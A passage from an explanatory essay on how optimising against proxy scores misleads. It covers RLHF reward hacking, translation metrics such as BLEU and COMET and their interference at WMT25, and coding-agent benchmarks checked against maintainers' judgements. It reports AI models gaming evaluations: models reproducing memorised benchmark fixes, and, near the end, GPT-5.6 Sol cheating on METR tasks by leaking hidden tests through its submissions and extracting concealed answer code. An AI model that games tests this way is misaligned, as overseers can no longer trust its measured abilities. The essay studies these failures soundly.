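The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from relabelling. The formula is the same as adding together k separate climbs of length d/k, so four rounds could reach a peak four times as high. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Relabelling also does not reduce the part of the loss that α captures, which comes from ordinary noise.

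*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper substitute, in which the reward model adapts during training using the language model's internal activations. These activations differed when the model was exploiting the reward, so they carry useful information. But they come from the model being trained, not from people, so they can't replace new judgements about what people want.

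A developer who knows what a model is exploiting can try to repair the reward itself. *IR³* (2026) aims to split a learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploits. The developer can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the other part as a penalty, or cap it. The repair depends on the split being right, because training will still reward any exploit left in the clean part.

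*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that developers need to both limit drift and repair the reward, because gentler optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward and even a repaired one can fail under enough pressure. This fits the earlier experiments, where better proxies moved the peak without removing it. The argument should also apply to training against rubrics, which can be incomplete too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to test the finished system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, however high its reward-model score is.

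## Machine translation, from word overlap to learned metrics

Translation researchers have compared automatic scores with human ratings for longer and on a larger scale than researchers in most other parts of machine learning. Much of this work happens at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run a regular competition since 2006. Teams translate the same unseen texts, people rate the results, and other teams test how well their metrics predict the ratings.

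BLEU, the metric that dominated the field for most of that time, came from IBM. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) complained that human evaluation could take months, while developers were changing their systems daily, and that it required labour that couldn't be reused. They proposed paying people once to write reference translations, then having a program compare every later output with those.

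### How BLEU works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each length n, it calculates a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Without a limit on repeats, a candidate could score well by repeating a common word. Against the reference "the doctor did not prescribe the drug", the candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 for single words. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the number of times it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the candidate scores 2 out of 7.

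Very short outputs can also have high precision. "The doctor" scores 1 for both single words and pairs, although most of the sentence is missing. To counter this, BLEU applies a brevity penalty, BP. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise. For "the doctor" it is e^(1 − 7/2), or about 0.08.

BLEU multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions. The standard version uses sequences of up to four words. With only one- and two-word sequences, the formula is

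BLEU = BP × √(p₁ × p₂).

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor did prescribe the drug | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| prescribe the drug the doctor did | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| the physician prescribed no medication | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0.67 | 0 |

The first candidate reverses the meaning, but all six of its words and four of its five word pairs occur in the reference, the exception being "did prescribe". The last candidate is a good translation but shares only one word with the reference. BLEU accepts several references, and the last candidate would score 1 if a second reference were identical to it, but many test sets have only one reference per sentence.

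The first candidate would also score 0 under the standard version, because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference and one zero makes the whole product zero. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where the program adds up the matches from all sentences before calculating the precisions. Dropping a "not" then loses a few matches out of thousands, about as many as dropping a "very".

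### Checking BLEU against people

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news translated into English by three programs and two people. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated 250 translations from 1 to 5. Across the five translators, BLEU's correlation with the average rating was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Both correlations are very high, but each is based on only five data points. BLEU also agreed more closely with the English speakers, who could not read the Chinese and so could not check whether the translations were faithful to it.

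Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Part of their argument is that cutting a candidate wherever a pair of neighbouring words fails to match the reference produces blocks that can go in any order without lowering the score. The second row of the table above is the first row with its two blocks swapped. A 20-word candidate with ten matching pairs has ten blocks, which can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, few of which would be grammatical English.

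They also found real cases where BLEU disagreed with human judges. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation run by the US standards agency NIST, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had edited that entry's output, which made it better but gave it different wording from the references. In a second comparison, people rated a commercial system built on hand-written rules above statistical systems that had higher BLEU scores. The statistical systems had learned from text like the references, so they tended to choose the same phrases. BLEU was therefore most misleading when the systems being compared worked in very different ways.

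In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed that one or two very bad systems can greatly inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. Suppose people rate four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 31, 33, 30 and 32. The correlation is zero. If a fifth system gets 40 from people and 10 from the metric, the correlation across all five is 0.99, yet the metric still cannot help anyone choose among the four good ones. The original validation of BLEU may have the same problem, since the two human translators scored far above the three programs.

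A more direct test is to count how often a metric ranks two systems in the same order as human raters do. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), using 2.3 million human judgements of more than 4,000 systems. BLEU agreed with people on about 75% of pairs, and the best metric, COMET, on about 83%. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to release.

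The human ratings in these comparisons also had problems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate the leading WMT systems of 2020 in two language directions. The translators saw each document in full and marked every error by type and severity, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In the version WMT now uses, a minor error generally carries a penalty of 1 point and a major error 5. Their ranking differed substantially from the official one, which relied on less expert raters. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, whereas the earlier raters had scored some machine output as high or higher. Some learned metrics matched the professionals' ratings better than the original human ratings did. A metric's scores may therefore have been accurate even when they seemed to conflict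 with "human judgement", and WMT changed its rating methods accordingly.

### Learned metrics

COMET, which the translation company Unbabel released in 2020, predicts the rating a person would give a translation. It therefore resembles the reward models used to train summarisers, but it learns mainly from ratings of single translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely used 2022 version. A multilingual language model converts the source sentence, the candidate and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A second network turns these into a predicted rating, and training adjusts both networks to reproduce ratings that people gave at earlier WMT competitions. Because "physician" and "doctor" get similar representations, a translation can score well without repeating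 the reference's words.

Related metrics such as CometKiwi compare the candidate directly with the source, without a reference. Researchers call this quality estimation. It gave metrics a new use, because a system can calculate these scores while translating, when no reference exists.

There are two common ways of doing that. Re-ranking is best-of-n selection with a quality estimate as the score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, uses a reference-based metric instead, with the candidates standing in for one another's references. If u(h, hⱼ) is the metric's score for candidate h when hⱼ serves as the reference, the system chooses the h that maximises

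(1/n) Σ u(h, hⱼ),

where the sum runs over all n candidates. The winner is the candidate that the metric judges most similar to the rest. Like any selection, both methods inflate the metric's score.

An invented example shows how MBR can select a translation with a serious mistake. A system writes three translations of a prescription. A and B correctly give the dose as 15 mg, while C reads more smoothly but gives it as 50 mg. A symmetric metric scores A with B at 0.90, A with C at 0.94, and B with C at 0.93. The averages over the other candidates are 0.92 for A, 0.915 for B and 0.935 for C, so the system outputs the wrong dose. If the metric subtracted 0.10 when the numbers in two translations differed, C's average would drop to 0.835 and the system would output A.

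In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for blind spots of this kind by using metrics to choose translations. Errors that a metric barely penalises should become more common when the metric is used to choose the output. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that training it on artificial examples of these errors did not fully fix the problem. Numbers and names are a small part of most sentences, so a metric can predict average ratings well and still miss errors that matter a great deal to a patient or a bank.

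Choosing translations by a metric often improves them. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared several forms of re-ranking and MBR with ordinary decoding, which searches for the translation to which the system assigns the highest probability. Overall, re-ranking and MBR did better on both automatic metrics and human assessment. One variant, re-ranking by a reference-free version of COMET alone, could not be told apart from the successful ones by its COMET score. It raised that score considerably, but human evaluators rated its translations below those from ordinary decoding.

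### Metric interference

The usual precaution is to optimise for one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether that is enough (*Adding Chocolate to MINT*, 2025). They call it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. Several of them work at Unbabel, so they were examining a problem with their own company's metric.

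They first looked at the selection of training data. From a pool of 10 million translated sentences, they chose 80,000 at random or the 80,000 with the best score from one of three metrics, and trained a small language model on each set. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that same metric. Most metrics still gave higher scores to models trained on selected data than to the one trained on random data. With the CometKiwi selection, for example, COMET rose from 76.8 to 79.3 and BLEU (here on a scale of 0 to 100) from 21.7 to 26.2. The improvement over random data therefore seemed real, though it was hard to tell which selection was best.

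MBR decoding had a stronger effect. The researchers gave a translation model 20 candidates to choose from and compared the result with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word each time.

| English to Chinese | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

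BLEURT is another learned metric. COMET and BLEURT each rose when the system optimised for that metric and fell slightly when it optimised for the other. BLEU fell by 4 to 5 points in both cases, though this does not by itself prove that the translations were worse, because BLEU penalises good paraphrases. In the other three language directions, COMET and BLEURT agreed, which would have looked like independent confirmation to anyone taking the usual precaution of checking a second metric.

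Pombal and colleagues compared changes in COMET and the character-based metric chrF sentence by sentence. When they replaced the model with a larger one, which should be a real improvement, the two scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they applied MBR with COMET instead, the scores moved in opposite directions for about a third of sentences. Sentences whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though by less. COMET and BLEURT have similar designs and training data, so they probably share errors, and selecting translations that benefit from one metric's errors also inflates the other's scores. The researchers found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT24, the 2024 competition.

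In that competition, Tower-v2, a system that used MBR with COMET, had come first in all eleven language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human ratings.

The researchers propose MintAdjust, a program that predicts what the COMET score would have been without interference. It first learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that were not selected using any metric. It then replaces the affected system's actual COMET score with one predicted from that system's scores on the other metrics. This requires no human ratings, but it assumes that the other metrics' distortions are smaller and partly cancel out.

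To test it, they used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric reproduced the human comparisons between Tower-v2 and other systems. For systems i and j, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value close to 0 if i is clearly better, close to 1 if j is, and about 0.5 if the two are hard to separate. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. The metric's agreement with the human ratings on that pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the p-values, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs. If the human ratings clearly favour i (0.01) and the metric's scores clearly favour j (0.99), the agreement is 0.02. If the metric's scores don't separate the two systems (0.5), it is 0.51.

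Over all pairs, MintAdjust and the uncorrected COMET scored practically the same, at 0.8278 and 0.8277. Against the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.685, compared with 0.678 for COMET and 0.648 for the ensemble of metrics that the organisers had used. A later variant, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from more systems, reached 0.866 over all pairs, but this may be partly luck because the researchers compared many variants on the same test data. They also tested the method on only one affected system. It may be more useful to know that other leading metrics, used individually, did no better than COMET on these comparisons, so switching metrics would not have helped.

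### The 2025 competition

By WMT25, optimising for metrics was common. Of the 36 teams that entered, eleven reported using MBR and nine separately mentioned quality estimation. The organisers could not have people rate every system, so they first ranked all entries automatically. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called AutoRank. For most language pairs it combines five scores, three from learned metrics (xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi) and two from language models used as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). The organisers rescale each score so that a few very poor systems do not compress the differences among the others. They then average the five with equal weight and rescale the average so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a value equal to the number of systems. An AutoRank of 5.4 therefore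 shows how far a system's average is from the best one, rather than its position in the ranking.

The organisers warned that this ranking might favour systems optimised for similar metrics, and said that human ratings would replace it. In November, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported those ratings in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For most language pairs, raters marked the minor and major errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

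Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the preliminary ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human evaluators put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs and usually placed Shy-hunyuan-MT lower. The rankings changed greatly for English to Japanese. The places below count only machine systems. A human translation scored 89.2, higher than all of them.

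| English to Japanese | Place by AutoRank | Place by human score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 79.9 |
| In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 85.8 |
| KIKIS | 6 | 14 | 76.2 |
| Algharb | 7 | 2 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 | 84.8 |

The order of the three systems with the highest human scores could be due to chance, but the gap of 5.9 points between Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT is statistically significant. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from a larger version of xCOMET and from a language-model judge prompted by the same method as the organisers' judges. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this training caused its fall. The training metrics were closely related to the evaluation metrics but not identical, as in the interference experiments. In2x used MBR, which may explain its fall too. KIKIS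 reported neither MBR nor quality estimation and still fell eight places, so interference is probably not the whole explanation.

The component scores in the preliminary ranking are consistent with this account. For Japanese, all three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both model judges ranked Gemini higher. Because the components had equal weights, the three related metrics outweighed the two judges. But one of the judges, GPT-4.1, also ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT third among all the systems, well above where people ranked it.

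Shy-hunyuan-MT still performed well after training against metrics. It was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs, and its human score for English to Chinese was 88.2, close to the winner's 88.4. But without ratings of the system from before that training, we can't tell whether the training improved its translations less than the metrics indicated or made them worse.

The reversal was far more extreme for English to Egyptian Arabic, probably for a different reason. Shy-hunyuan-MT again came first by AutoRank, but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 highest among the machines, at 77.0, though it was tenth in the preliminary ranking. Command A rose from fifteenth to second. According to Kocmi and colleagues, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic. A quality-estimation metric usually has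 no information about which variety the user wants, so it can give a high score to fluent text in the wrong one. The prompt for the model judges did name the target language, and the five systems that GPT-4.1 scored highest as a judge were the same five that people scored highest. GPT-4.1's own output was among those it rated, but it scored Gemini's slightly higher.

Lavie and colleagues used the human ratings to compare the metrics. Averaged over 14 language pairs, soft pairwise accuracy was 0.849 for GPT-4.1 as a judge, 0.770 for BLEU and 0.709 for the 2022 version of COMET, which had outperformed BLEU in the Microsoft comparison four years earlier. CometKiwi scored only 0.526. As a check, the organisers included a program that receives the source text but not the translation, and it scored 0.509.

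Some of that decline comes from the competition itself, because the organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the passages were longer than the sentences COMET was trained on, and the languages were more varied. Optimising systems for metrics also contributed. When the researchers recalculated the agreement on a selection meant to reduce the influence of such systems, COMET rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769. BLEU may have held up partly because developers had stopped optimising for it, in which case its advantage could disappear if they started again.

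The human ratings were more reliable for some languages than for others. All the raters for a language scored one common set of translations, so the organisers could measure agreement. The average correlation between two raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, with three raters, but only 0.28 for Japanese, with 40. Averaging hundreds of ratings per system removes much of the random noise, but not any bias the raters share. For Maasai the correlation was 0.17, and even the professional human translation averaged 9.6 out of 100, so it is unclear whether the translations were poor or the ratings were wrong. A researcher who re-examined part of the Serbian data found that raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. Some had also penalised whole passages for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, with scores anywhere from 10 to 90.

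Metrics also affect which systems people rate. The organisers sent about 18 systems per language pair to the raters, and AutoRank remains the official result for the others. They first chose the eight best small open systems, then filled the remaining places by AutoRank. For Egyptian Arabic, this rule admitted IRB-MT, which was only 22nd in the preliminary ranking. Raters scored it 51.9, sixth among the machines and far above Shy-hunyuan-MT. They never saw several systems with better AutoRanks than IRB-MT, including Qwen3-235B and a larger version of AyaExpanse.

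## Coding agents graded by tests and by maintainers

A program can check software more directly than it can check a translation, because it can run the software. Programmers write tests, which are short pieces of code that call other code with a known input and check the result. Passing a test shows that the code works on that input, so tests are a much closer proxy for good software than shared words are for a good translation. But they still leave out a lot of what the people who run a software project care about.

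Developers use tests to score coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. A widely used benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, whose workings OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The problems come from the original SWE-bench of 2023, which drew on 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a feature) that the project has since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent can't see:

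- tests that fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix;
- regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch has not broken anything else.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups. The tests for the fix come from the pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) in which a person originally resolved the issue. The maintainers responsible for the project read a pull request and either merge it into the code or ask for changes.

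Some tests in the original benchmark rejected correct patches, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one independently. In August 2024 it released 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

One of the 500 problems is a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix changed the end of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z`. An agent could instead add 20 lines of code that check each character of the username for a line break. Both patches would pass a test that tries such a username, but the maintainers would probably reject the longer one because they would have to review it and maintain it for years. Maintainers also expect a patch to follow the project's style and to come with documentation and new tests. The target property is whether they would merge the patch, and the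 benchmark's tests check only part of that.

### METR's first comparison

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in August 2025. METR's *Research Update* used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, taken from METR's trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced developers. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted all 18, and METR ran the agent's patches against the tests the maintainers had written for their own versions.

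The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each patch, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests.

| Problem found in the patch | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
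|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these five problems. Apart from the main function, patches that passed the tests had about as many problems as patches that failed, though four patches are too few to establish that.

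METR calculates that the remaining 26 minutes of work is about a third of the 1.3 hours the whole task took a person, so patches that passed the tests still needed a good deal of work. This figure is rough because METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, made the estimates. If the four issues were easier than average, more than a third of the work remained. Four patches are also too few to show how often maintainers would merge one that passes. If they would merge half of them, there would still be about a 6% chance that they rejected all four.

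Both projects are also mature and have hundreds of contributors, so their maintainers insist on documentation and consistent style. A small company's internal tool might not need either. METR used a basic agent and spent only a few hours improving its instructions. METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might have narrowed the gap.

### The maintainers' review

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by agents. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The agents used GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the oldest from mid-2024.

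METR asked the maintainers to decide as they would in real life, but did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written each patch. The maintainers may still have recognised some human patches or guessed from the style. They also had no access to the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, since all four passing patches in the earlier study were missing tests.

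Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR mixed in 47 original human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that whether a nearly finished patch is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. METR therefore divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

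On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the score from the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the underlying averages. If T is the percentage of patches that passed the tests and M the percentage that maintainers accepted, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2,

so T is about 58 and M about 23. Out of every 100 attempts, 58 passed the tests and maintainers accepted 23, which the adjustment raises to 33. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

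The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, the share of passing patches that deserve merging falls from 58% to 51%. The 68% is uncertain too, because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which by itself would put the gap anywhere between 16 and 29 points.

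Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or failing to resolve the issue. A patch can pass every test and still not resolve the issue, because the tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and had only quality problems. The test score therefore rose much more than the acceptance rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

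METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. The exact figures are unstable because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

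The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The results also differ between projects.

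| Project | Average gap between tests and maintainers (points) | How much faster test scores rose (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 |

In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large gap between test scores and acceptance for pytest could be due to strict project standards or a strict reviewer.

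METR claims that someone who reads a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without further tuning or human feedback. It does not claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR also used a single agent setup and thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems.

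The models were also old by the time the study appeared. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that much of the excitement about coding agents at the time was about newer models that METR had not tested. It also cites Joel Becker, one of the researchers, as saying that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. That is true if human-judged results improve as fast as benchmark results, but the study's evidence on trends is too weak to show whether they do.

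Newer agents have improved on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. These are a company's estimates about its own staff's work, and they measure whether agents completed a task, not whether an outside maintainer would merge the code.

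### Correct patches that fail the tests

Tests also reject correct work. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

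In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. For example, one issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type information when drawing diagrams. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked its diagrams.

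In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue did not describe. For example, one human pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs. The benchmark described only one of them to the agent but tested all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

An agent can still pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the issue did not clearly request, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of the human fixes for some problems. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

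SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI recommended the benchmark but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. In the first, coding agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

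Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions, so correct patches could fail. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete patches could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the leading model must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the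 projects' records of past changes.

METR found far fewer wrongful rejections in its March study. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue (3.7%). This differs from OpenAI's 59.4% largely because the samples differ. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests should be most common among such problems. About 82 of the 138 were flawed, which is 16.4% of the full benchmark. METR pooled patches from several models, some weaker than o3, and weaker models fail many problems whose tests are fine. Its 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

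OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR counted failed patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch can be wrong even when the problem's tests are unfair, or correct but too untidy to merge.

Flawed tests matter for METR's main result, which counts every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. If 16.4% of METR's issues had flawed tests, and every patch for those issues failed although it deserved merging, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. The real correction should be much smaller, because many of those patches would have been wrong or badly written.

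### Tasks that no program can grade

Repairing the tests would not help evaluate work that has no tests. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) make this argument about benchmarks in general. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they choose tasks with a clear goal and an easily checked result. Real work often lacks both. Lee notes that it may be unclear what needs doing, that goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

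The bias probably grows with the length of the task, because a month-long project includes many decisions about what is worth doing, while fixing a typo leaves little room for judgement. Training adds to the problem. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks that a program can check, so agents improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. If this is right, an agent that completes half of the eight-hour tasks in a benchmark will complete fewer than half of the eight-hour tasks in an office.

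METR has acknowledged the limitation in its own tasks. Its original paper on time horizons, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, says that automatic scoring tends to reduce open-endedness and the need for "sensible value judgments". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that agents do substantially worse when evaluators score their work as a whole. Witkin thinks we can therefore learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether models will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a long task with a checkable result can still require planning and good choices, and success on it is some evidence of those abilities.

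In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on coding and similar tasks remained exponential. The argument predicts this pattern, and the models were recent. But METR's own employees judged whether the evaluations were useful, and two tasks are too few to show how large the gap is across other kinds of work.

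The same concern affects estimates of how fast models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that the underlying index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

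Naam compares such benchmarks with OpenAI's figures on its internal work. He argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The internal figures support him on the level of performance, but they don't show agents doing consistently better at work that is easier to check. In OpenAI's task-level breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code is usually easier to test than most work, so something other than ease of grading must also affect how well agents do on real tasks.

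### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when a program can grade every task, the final score may depend on how people interpret a few results. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June while measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same agent setup.

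| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The treatment makes such a difference because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which has the form

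p = σ(a − b log₂ t),

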